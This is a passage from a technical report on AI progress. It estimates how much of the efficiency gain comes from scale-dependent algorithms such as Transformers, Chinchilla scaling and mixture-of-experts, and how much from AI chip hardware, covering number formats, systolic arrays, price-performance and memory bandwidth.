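With the fitted exponents *a* and *b*, the power of *C* is 0.093/0.067 − 1, or about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the advantage would be the same at every scale. Within the experiments, the advantage grows from 7.9 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3 to 29 times less to reach 4.4. Extrapolating the fitted curves to the larger training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times.

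The 2017-style Transformer has an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the smaller components as equally useful at every scale. This is an approximation, because with these exponents in the formula, the modern version's advantage would still grow about 1.7-fold if compute rose by a factor of 100,000.

### What the extrapolation accounts for

On the trend that Gundlach and colleagues use, a typical notable model took about 1.3 × 10²² operations to train by 2023. The table gives their estimates at that scale. They published the gains and the 72% share, and the other two shares can be calculated from the same logarithms.

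| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Smaller components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The middle row is about how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many weights but only 1.9 times as many tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that weights and tokens should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

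Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain without new training runs. They assumed that the Chinchilla law was correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 18-fold at 10²⁴, so the mistake wasted little compute while training runs were small. The amount actually wasted is unclear, because nobody knows which rule many developers were following.

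The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate of 22,000 and corresponds to progress by a factor of about 2.1 a year. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930.

### How much the small models can prove

The largest LSTM took roughly 10¹⁷ operations to train, assuming six operations per weight and token. The figures for 2023 therefore extrapolate the fitted curves by about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents lead to very large errors in the results. Changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed. Agreement with the earlier estimate to within a factor of 6.5 is therefore weak confirmation. The two scale-dependent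 changes still accounted for most of the gain in every variant that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

The LSTM's exponent is also open to doubt. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers, but they have published very little on scaling LSTMs. If large LSTMs need different settings, a poorly tuned series would improve too slowly and make the Transformer's advantage appear to grow faster than it does. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was far worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, so they could not detect improvements that help with long texts.

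The mixture-of-experts figure may be too low. A commenter on MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which announced the paper, objected that a fair comparison at equal compute must let each design use its own best ratio of tokens to weights. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies, one that found a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute. If the figure is too low, the share of progress that depends on scale would be higher than the 88% in the table.

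The measured rate of progress also depends on which old design serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise using the same methods. The series' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so relative to them the rate of improvement is zero. Both measurements are correct, even though nothing new is invented after the first model. A high rate relative to a 2012 design therefore doesn't guarantee that developers are still improving on current ones.

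### A test at two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until training runs are large. From published results, they estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times from the Transformer and 7 to 11 times from mixture-of-experts, and class both as compute-dependent. Layer normalisation and rotary encoding, which they class as compute-independent, brought gains of about 1.7 times each.

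Some of these estimates are rough. The 11-fold figure, for example, compares the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also differed in their chips, data and other methods. The Transformer doesn't fit neatly in the compute-dependent class, because Gundlach and colleagues found it well ahead of the LSTM even in tiny training runs.

Sanderson and colleagues then trained two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and about 110 million weights, and added each improvement in turn. A gain below 1 means the model needed more compute than the unmodified version.

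| Improvement | Expected type | Gain, 50 million weights | Gain, 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

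Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing stored results among parts of the attention step, and sparse attention relates each token to only some of the earlier ones. Both did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted, but neither outperformed the unmodified version. The combined gain from the supposedly scale-independent improvements fell by almost half as the model grew, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they help equally at every scale.

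Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend. All runs also stopped after 50,000 steps, while full training of the larger model takes about 600,000, so methods that mainly speed up early training would look better than they are. One result also contradicts the paper's definition of the gain. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified version in the same number of steps, which should have given it a gain above 1.

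### Varying the data as well

Both studies kept the training text fixed, so neither could measure the contribution of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both the text and the model recipe. They took a published recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Loss is not comparable across different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice.

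Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data alone improved efficiency 12-fold, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe alone improved it 3.7-fold. Changing both improved it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains from data and recipes seem to overlap, as those from the Transformer's components did.

The choice of test probably explains part of the data's large contribution. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three. Newer datasets use filters that select text likely to improve a model's scores, which favours them on tests made up of questions.

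Patel and Han also doubt that the data gains would be as large at the frontier. Useless text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity, whereas a large model can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still benefit from the extra volume. They think better model recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and staying within memory limits. Experiments with small models can't measure that benefit because small models never run into those limits.

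### What follows if the gains depend on scale

If the experiments are right, part of the progress that the statistical studies credit to algorithms comes from larger training runs, and would shrink if the runs stopped growing. Based on the exponents for the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, the Transformer's advantage grows roughly 1.7-fold a year when training compute grows fivefold a year. If budgets were flat and compute grew only 1.43-fold a year, the advantage would grow by about 12% a year.

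Whether algorithms or hardware contributed more also depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. For developers at the frontier, algorithms contributed far more than hardware over the same period, because the same inventions brought larger gains when used with more compute.

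Large developers may also have an advantage in finding the next such invention. A method that works well only at scale can look mediocre in a small test, so a laboratory with little compute may discard it. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson, a co-author of the two-size study, replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outside researchers can get. This supports an advantage for rich laboratories, but it also implies that they don't need a full-scale run to test each idea.

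Restricting access to chips would then slow algorithmic progress as well as limit the size of models. Sanderson and colleagues expect such controls to delay the largest advances without stopping the smaller ones that work at any scale. Forethought draws a similar conclusion about proposals to cap training runs. One proposed treaty would set the cap at 10²⁴ operations and also restrict algorithmic research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that fall depends on ever-larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and research would need less restriction. Letting training runs grow while trying to hold back algorithms would be harder to carry out, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements easier to notice.

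Using figures from the earlier version of the Gundlach paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled every 7 months along the historical path of rising compute, but every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from one change, the switch to Transformers. This could mean that progress would be slow if compute stopped growing, but Forethought points out that the evidence could also support the opposite view. If each new scale makes different improvements possible, the record at 10¹⁸ operations is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at today's scale or beyond.

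These experiments concern the main training run. Forethought thinks that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the method behind reasoning models, probably depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. No experiment has yet measured how the gain from this method changes with compute.

### Byrnes's account and the replies

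In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts most of these experimental results and argues that the estimate by Ho and colleagues largely reflects the growing payoff from the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, rather than a steady stream of inventions. Byrnes estimates that the core learning method has improved less than 10-fold since the Transformer arrived, or about 30% a year. This figure allows up to 3-fold for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5-fold for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2-fold for tricks they left out.

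Byrnes attributes the remaining improvement to better data, methods for handling long texts, and engineering that uses the chips more fully. The engineering gains can't continue exponentially, because utilisation has a ceiling. Byrnes is therefore sceptical of the much higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some engineering work that only keeps utilisation steady as clusters grow. Amodei has seen far more large training runs than any of the critics, but he has not published a breakdown that would settle the matter.

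One commenter on the essay listed 15 techniques from DeepSeek and Kimi models that the experiments left out, including an optimiser called Muon that the commenter credits with a twofold gain. A member of the Gundlach team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to mid-2023, the same period as the estimate it was testing. The omissions therefore don't weaken the paper's account of that period, but they limit what can be concluded from it about progress since then.

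The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute, and took this as evidence of hidden algorithmic advances. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. Neither explanation can be ruled out, since the models differed in both data and methods.

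A commenter raised a more serious objection, that the switch from LSTMs to Transformers may explain less of the original statistical estimate than Byrnes supposes. The estimate's dataset includes many Transformers of different sizes released after 2018. If the later ones had been no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the fitted equation should have shown no progress among them. The commenter added that the estimate is very noisy because compute and release date rise together so closely in the data.

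The experiments by Patel and Han bear directly on this because they compare different years' methods at the same compute. They found progress of 1.57 times a year, which on a logarithmic scale is less than half as fast as the 2.7 times a year from the statistical fit. Most of this progress came from data. Their models were too small to benefit from many scale-dependent improvements, so both rates could be right for the conditions they describe.

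Anson Ho, joint first author of the statistical estimate, largely accepts that scale matters. But in the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Ho also says that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain that, and Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause.

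## Measurements of chip performance and price

Chips are easier to measure than algorithms because manufacturers publish how many operations per second each chip can perform. Estimates of progress can still differ, because a chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses, and formats have changed over time. By Nvidia's count, the speed of a single chip roughly doubled every year from 2012 to 2024. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that speed grew only 36% a year with the format held at 16 bits.

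### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has published a breakdown of the company's figure. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compared the K20X of 2012, at 3.94 trillion operations per second, with the H100, at 4,000 trillion. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extended the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion. The last column of the table is calculated from the published factors.

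| Source of gain | Change | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of logarithmic gain to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 32 bits to 8, then 4 | 16× | 32× | 41% |
| Complex instructions | One instruction multiplies whole small matrices | 12.5× | 12.5× | 30% |
| Smaller transistors | 28-nanometre process to 5, then 4 | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | Chip skips half the weights | 2× | 2× | 8% |
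| Die size | Two pieces of silicon in one package | – | 2× | 8% |
| Product | | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

Smaller transistors let designers fit more arithmetic units on a chip and run each one on less energy. Process names such as "28 nanometres" and "4 nanometres" no longer describe real dimensions. Dally (2026), in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, said that the spacing between wires shrank by slightly less than a factor of three between those two processes, although the numbers in their names differ by a factor of seven. The cost per transistor is also falling more slowly. *Defying Moore*, an article in the magazine of the computing society ACM, estimates that it fell by 38% between the 12- and 7-nanometre processes, but by only 19% between 7 and 3.

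Manufacturing equipment can print a single die, or piece of silicon, only up to a certain size. The B200 gets around this limit by joining two maximum-size dies with a link that carries 10 trillion bytes per second. Using two dies doubles both the chip's speed and the amount of silicon it needs, so price-performance improves much less than speed.

Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for the same overhead. Before a chip can do any arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. On a GPU this overhead takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total takes only 1.5. Dally scales all these figures to an older manufacturing process. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices, which involves 64 multiplications and 64 additions. It runs on units that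 Nvidia calls tensor cores. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the chip incurs the overhead only once. By these figures, the energy for each multiplication and addition together falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 2.2, a 14-fold reduction, which is close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

The split between formats and instructions is partly a matter of convention. The Next Platform, a trade publication, credits formats with only a factor of 4 in the same thousandfold gain and architecture with 100. Its factor of 4 is the fall from 32 bits to 8. Dally uses 16 because multiplication involves every pair of bits from the two numbers, so its energy falls with the square of the length. Dally's slides give estimates of 3.1 picojoules for multiplying two 32-bit integers and 0.2 for two 8-bit integers, a ratio of about 16. But a chip also has to move and add numbers, and the energy for those operations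 falls more slowly. Formats therefore contribute a factor of between 4 and 16 to the H100's speed, depending on how much of the chip's energy and area goes to multiplication.

Most of the fivefold performance increase from the H100 to the B200 comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers and adding a second die. Each change accounts for a factor of two, which leaves a factor of 1.25 for everything else.

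### How a systolic array works

Google's TPUs reduce overhead further with a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that pass numbers to their neighbours at every tick of the chip's clock. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the first TPU, which has a 256-by-256 grid.

Suppose the input matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and the weight matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Inputs then enter from the left and move right, while partial sums move down. Inputs to the lower row of cells start one tick later, so that each arrives at the same time as its partial sum.

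| Tick | Top left (holds 5) | Top right (holds 6) | Bottom left (holds 7) | Bottom right (holds 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | – |
| 3 | – | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | – | – | – | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The results in bold leave the bottom of the grid and form the product, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). To get the 19, the top left cell multiplies 1 by 5 and passes the resulting 5 down. On the next tick, the cell below multiplies 2 by 7 and adds the 5. Meanwhile, the input 1 moves right, where the next cell uses it again.

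These eight multiplications have 16 operands, but the chip reads only eight numbers from memory, because it uses every input and every weight twice. Larger grids save more reads. In the first TPU, each input passes through 256 cells, so the array can do 65,536 multiplications per tick while reading 256 new inputs.

Reducing memory reads saves energy because reading a number takes more energy than doing arithmetic on it. In Dally's estimates, multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules. Reading one such number takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, about 50 from a large memory elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. A general-purpose processor also spends about 250 picojoules handling each instruction, even one that only adds two 16-bit numbers, where the addition itself takes 0.03 picojoules. By contrast, a single TPU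 instruction can keep the array busy for thousands of clock cycles, and the chip's control circuits take up only 2% of the die.

A bigger array isn't always faster. Jouppi and colleagues give the example of a 600 × 600 matrix, which the 256 × 256 array processes as nine tiles in 18 microseconds. A 512 × 512 array would need only four tiles, but each would take four times as long to load, for a total of 32 microseconds. The tiles at the edges of the matrix would also leave much of the larger array unused.

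In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The ordinary method, which these arrays use, takes about n³. The result matters little for real chips for now because it describes how the work grows for enormous matrices. Chips multiply small tiles of fixed size and save energy mainly by moving less data.

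### The first TPU against its rivals

Google began designing the TPU in 2013, after projecting that three minutes of voice search per user per day would force it to double its data centres. The chip went into service in 2015 and only ran trained models. Jouppi and colleagues compared it with an Intel server processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU on six neural networks that made up 95% of this work at Google. On average, the TPU was 15 to 30 times as fast and did 30 to 80 times as many operations per watt.

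That efficiency range leaves out the power used by the server that holds the chips. With that power included, the TPU did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as the Intel processor and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

Part of the advantage came from the number format, since the TPU calculated with 8-bit integers and the K80 with longer floating-point numbers. Part also came from the TPU's predictable timing. One of the six networks had to answer within 7 milliseconds, so the GPU could not wait to collect large batches of requests and reached only 37% of its maximum throughput, while the TPU reached 80% of its own. Jouppi and colleagues expected later GPUs to improve at this work, and Nvidia introduced its matrix instructions the same year the paper appeared. The 2017 figures are good evidence of what specialisation achieved at the time, but a buyer can't use them to compare a current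 TPU with a current GPU.

### Shorter numbers and skipped zeros

A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. Dally told The Next Platform that simply switching a model from 8 bits to 4 makes its accuracy "drop precipitously". Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses two techniques to limit this loss.

The first is clipping, which replaces every weight beyond a cut-off with the cut-off value. In an example from Dally's 2026 talk, a few of a layer's weights are as large as 0.8 in either direction, but most lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The 16 values that 4 bits can represent would be about 0.11 apart if spaced evenly across the full range. Clipping at −0.2 and 0.2 reduces the spacing to about 0.03, so the common weights become much more precise and only the few outliers become less accurate. Dally says a well-chosen cut-off makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

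NVFP4 also gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale, so a group of small numbers can have a narrower range than large numbers elsewhere in the layer. The scale takes up 8 bits, which adds half a bit per number and makes NVFP4 effectively a 4.5-bit format.

As with earlier formats, the gain requires both circuits that support the lower precision and a model that tolerates it. If neither produces any gain without the other, the Shapley method that Ho and colleagues applied to language models would split the credit equally between them. About 20 percentage points of the gain in the table of Dally's factors would then move from hardware to methods.

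The gain from sparsity also depends on both hardware and algorithms. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros only when at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. A developer has to force the smallest weights to zero in that pattern and then retrain the model to recover its accuracy. Developers who don't do this don't get the twofold speedup, although the peak speeds that Dally compares include it.

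Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room left below 4 bits. Dally disagrees, and said in the 2026 talk that chips can go "quite a bit less than four bits", hinting at unreleased Nvidia products. Even if he is right, the remaining gains must be smaller, because formats halved three times from 32 bits to 4 and can halve only twice more to reach 1 bit.

Each halving of number length also saves less energy than the last, because the chip still has to add up the products. Dally's slides estimate that an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and adding the result to a 32-bit running total takes 0.1. If multiplication energy keeps falling with the square of the length, going from 8 bits to 4 would cut the combined energy from 0.3 picojoules to roughly 0.15, but going from 4 to 2 would cut it only to about 0.11. Using fewer bits for the running total would save energy, with some loss of accuracy.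 Dally concedes that the next step will be harder than the earlier ones.

### What a dollar buys

A faster chip is a better purchase only if its price rises by less than its speed. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar of AI chip spending has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years. The series covers 24 kinds of chip and ends in the last quarter of 2025, because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates:

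**Performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)**

Performance here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. A chip that doubles its speed by using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones therefore scores the same. The 49% figure leaves out most of the benefit of shorter formats, so developers who adopt them gain more than it indicates.

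The following table shows average performance per dollar in the last quarter of 2025, calculated from Epoch AI's published figures. Multiplying the spending on each chip by its performance per dollar gives the performance bought, and dividing total performance by total spending gives the average.

| Chip | Spending, billion dollars | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | Performance bought |
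|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Others | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | 2.32 | 139.8 |

The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92, so performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years. Nearly all of the increase came between the third quarter of 2024, when the average was still 1.03, and the third quarter of 2025, when it reached 2.27. Over that year, most of the spending moved from H100s and similar chips to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

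Twelve quarters with one change of chip generation are weak evidence for a long-run growth rate. The fitted trend gives 49% a year, but comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%. Epoch AI's longer records also show slower growth. The introduction to its hardware database gives 30% a year for leading chips, and its overview gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 32% a year.

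Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips covers a longer period. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, but it delivers roughly 200 times the performance. By Epoch AI's unrounded figures, that is about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over the nine years, performance rose 80% a year and price rose 21%, so performance per dollar also rose about 49% a year. The match with the recent series is partly luck, because the result depends on which two chips are compared.

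For Google's and Amazon's chips, Epoch AI uses the price the companies pay to have them made. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit margin. This makes the in-house chips look better than they would to an outside buyer, but it doesn't explain the trend, which also appears among Nvidia chips alone. The same calculation gives 0.75 for Nvidia's A100 and H100 in early 2023 and 2.13 for its H100, H200 and Blackwell chips in late 2025, a 2.8-fold rise.

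The series also uses a single estimated price for most chips, so it doesn't show later discounts. The prices cover the accelerator but not the server or network around it. The performance figures are peaks from specification sheets, which real jobs on many connected chips don't reach.

### Energy and memory bandwidth

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar pace. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that operations per watt double every two years. The overview that Epoch AI updated in November 2026 also gives 40% a year, but with a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. In the overview's example, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an increase of 32% a year.

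Dally reports a much larger gain in efficiency, 1,250-fold in 12 years, or 81% a year. Most of the difference again comes from number formats, which contributed a factor of 32, and sparsity, which contributed a factor of 2. Without them, the gain is about 20-fold, or 28% a year.

Performance per watt and performance per dollar have grown at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws roughly as much power as before. Epoch AI therefore expects total energy use to keep rising with spending on chips.

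Memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than peak speed. The A100 can read 2 trillion bytes and perform up to 1,248 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to slides published by ACM. The B200 can read 8 trillion bytes and perform 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to Dally's slides. Bandwidth rose fourfold, while peak operations rose 16-fold. But a 4-bit weight takes up half as much memory as an 8-bit one, so the B200 can read about eight times as many 4-bit weights per second as the A100 can read 8-bit weights.

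With the format fixed at 16 bits and sparsity left out, the imbalance looks different again.

| Chip | Bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Operations per byte needed to keep the chip busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2.0 | 312 | 156 |
| H100 | 3.35 | 989 | 295 |
| B200 | 8.0 | 2,250 | 281 |

Arithmetic performance grew faster than bandwidth between the A100 and the H100, but bandwidth kept pace after that. The larger gap in Dally's figures for the B200 exists only for developers who use the 4-bit format.

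Faster arithmetic helps less when memory can't supply data quickly enough. The first TPU needed to perform about 1,350 operations per byte read from memory to reach full speed, and on four of its six test networks it spent much of its time waiting for weights. It averaged 21 trillion operations per second across the six, out of a possible 92. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that four times the memory bandwidth would have made the chip about three times as fast on average, but a faster clock would have made almost no difference.

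*Defying Moore* applies the same reasoning to smaller transistors. In one example, a job resembling a language model runs for 100 seconds on a 12-nanometre chip, spending 64 seconds on arithmetic, 26 on reading memory and 10 on other delays. A 3-nanometre chip of the same size could do the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, in about 4 seconds, and the other delays would also shrink to about 4 seconds. Reading memory would still take 26 seconds, because smaller transistors don't increase memory bandwidth. The whole job would take 34 seconds, so it would run only 2.9 times as fast.

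Peak operations can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports on an index that also counts memory and the links between chips. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of computing power became about 1.8 times as useful for work that depends heavily on memory and communication.

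### Limits to specialisation

If transistors improve only slowly, further progress depends on designing chips that use them better. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that gains from better design eventually run out, because there are only so many ways to arrange a given calculation on a given amount of silicon. They measure the benefit of design by dividing a chip's total improvement by the improvement expected from its transistors alone. They estimate the transistors' contribution with a model fitted to the data sheets of more than 2,600 processors.

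Chips for mining Bitcoin repeat one fixed calculation, which makes them an extreme case of specialisation. Their speed per unit of area rose 510-fold, but better transistors account for a factor of 307 and design for only about 1.7. The earlier switch from general processors to dedicated chips had brought a huge one-time gain. For GPUs running video games, frame rates rose four- to sixfold in six years, and design contributed between nothing and a factor of about 1.4. Design contributed more for neural networks, then a young field, with gains of up to sixfold within four years on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured.

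Nvidia's record since then looks like a counterexample. Dividing the thousandfold gain by Dally's 2.5 for smaller transistors leaves a factor of 400 for number formats, instructions and sparsity. The comparison is loose because it uses peak speeds, while Fuchs and Wentzlaff mostly used measured performance, but the difference is far too large for that alone to explain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also assumed that transistors would stop shrinking at 5 nanometres, and manufacturers have since gone further.

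Their argument fits the future of these gains better than the past decade. Instruction overhead on Nvidia's current GPUs is down to about 11%, so removing it would speed up the arithmetic by no more than about 12%. The width of number formats can be halved at most twice more. A second die can double a chip's speed again, but the buyer must pay for the extra silicon.

*Defying Moore* argues for more optimism about design. It describes a chip called Galileo that, in simulations, outperforms the A100 and H100 despite using the older 12-nanometre process. Galileo saves area by leaving out parts of a GPU that neural networks don't need, such as circuits for 64-bit arithmetic. The simulations didn't require anyone to manufacture the chip or write software for it, so they are weaker evidence than a working product. Nvidia has built a small test chip that does nearly 100 trillion 4-bit operations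 per second per watt, about ten times the H100's efficiency at 8 bits. But the test chip measures 0.15 square millimetres and reached its best figure at very low voltage, with half the inputs set to zero.

Too much specialisation is also risky while algorithms are still changing. Dally gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which used a new form of attention that a chip hard-wired for the old form could not have run well. Nvidia therefore builds dedicated hardware for matrix multiplication, which almost every model needs, and leaves the rest programmable.

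Dally's 2024 forecast implies much slower gains from hardware than in the past. Efficiency had improved 1,250-fold from all sources in the previous 12 years. He expected about another tenfold improvement from sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a 10- to 100-fold improvement from more efficient and more specialised models.

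## Benchmarks of complete systems

How much text a machine produces depends on its chips' peak speed, its memory, the links between its chips, its software and the number of people using the model at once. Two machines with the same peak speed can therefore produce very different amounts of text, so comparing them requires running or simulating the whole system.

### When memory is the limit

With 16-bit numbers, the H100 needs about 300 requests per batch before arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. The calculation for Nvidia's B200 with 4-bit numbers is similar. The B200 performs up to 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations and reads 8 trillion bytes per second, and each weight takes up half a byte. For a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with *N* weights and a batch of *B* requests:

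**Reading time = 0.5 × N / (8 × 10¹²) seconds**

**Arithmetic time = 2 × N × B / (9 × 10¹⁵) seconds**

The two times are equal when *B* is about 280. *N* cancels out, so the threshold is the same for small and large models. With a single request, the B200 would use less than 0.4% of its peak arithmetic.

The B200's specifications are consistent with other figures, although Nvidia sells more than one version of the chip. Its 4-bit peak of 9,000 trillion operations per second is four times its 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion, as expected after halving the number of bits twice. *InferenceX Articles*, a collection from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a server with eight B200s a total bandwidth of 64 trillion bytes per second, or 8 trillion per chip. The version in Nvidia's GB200 racks is slightly faster, according to the rack specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*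 (2026). Dally's figure of 20,000 trillion includes the gain from sparsity.

| Chip | Trillion 4-bit operations per second | Trillion bytes per second | Requests needed before arithmetic is the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 9,000 | 8 | 281 |
| GB200 | 10,000 | 8 | 313 |
| GB300 | 15,000 | 8 | 469 |

The GB300 has 50% higher peak compute than the GB200 but the same memory bandwidth, so with fewer than about 310 requests, both would generate text from this simple model at the same speed.

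Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches. Each token uses only a few experts, but the tokens in a large batch together use nearly all of them, so the chip still has to read almost every weight. If each token used a thirtieth of the weights, the B200's threshold would rise to about 8,400 requests.

The calculation also leaves out stored context. The chip keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to reprocess the conversation for every new token. Requests in a batch share the weights, but each has its own context, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount of context the chip must read per request.

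Epoch AI modelled both effects for a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion weights. Each request has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. Over the whole answer, the rack spends 868 milliseconds reading weights, plus about 0.5 milliseconds per request reading context. The arithmetic takes at most 0.5 milliseconds per request, so reading memory remains the limit during text generation at any batch size.

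Processing the prompts takes another millisecond of arithmetic per request and hardly any memory time, so the rack can do this work for new requests while it waits for memory on the others. Arithmetic then takes 1.5 milliseconds per request in total and becomes the limit at about 870 requests, or 12 per chip. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, it becomes the limit at only 130 requests for the entire rack.

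### Splitting a model across chips

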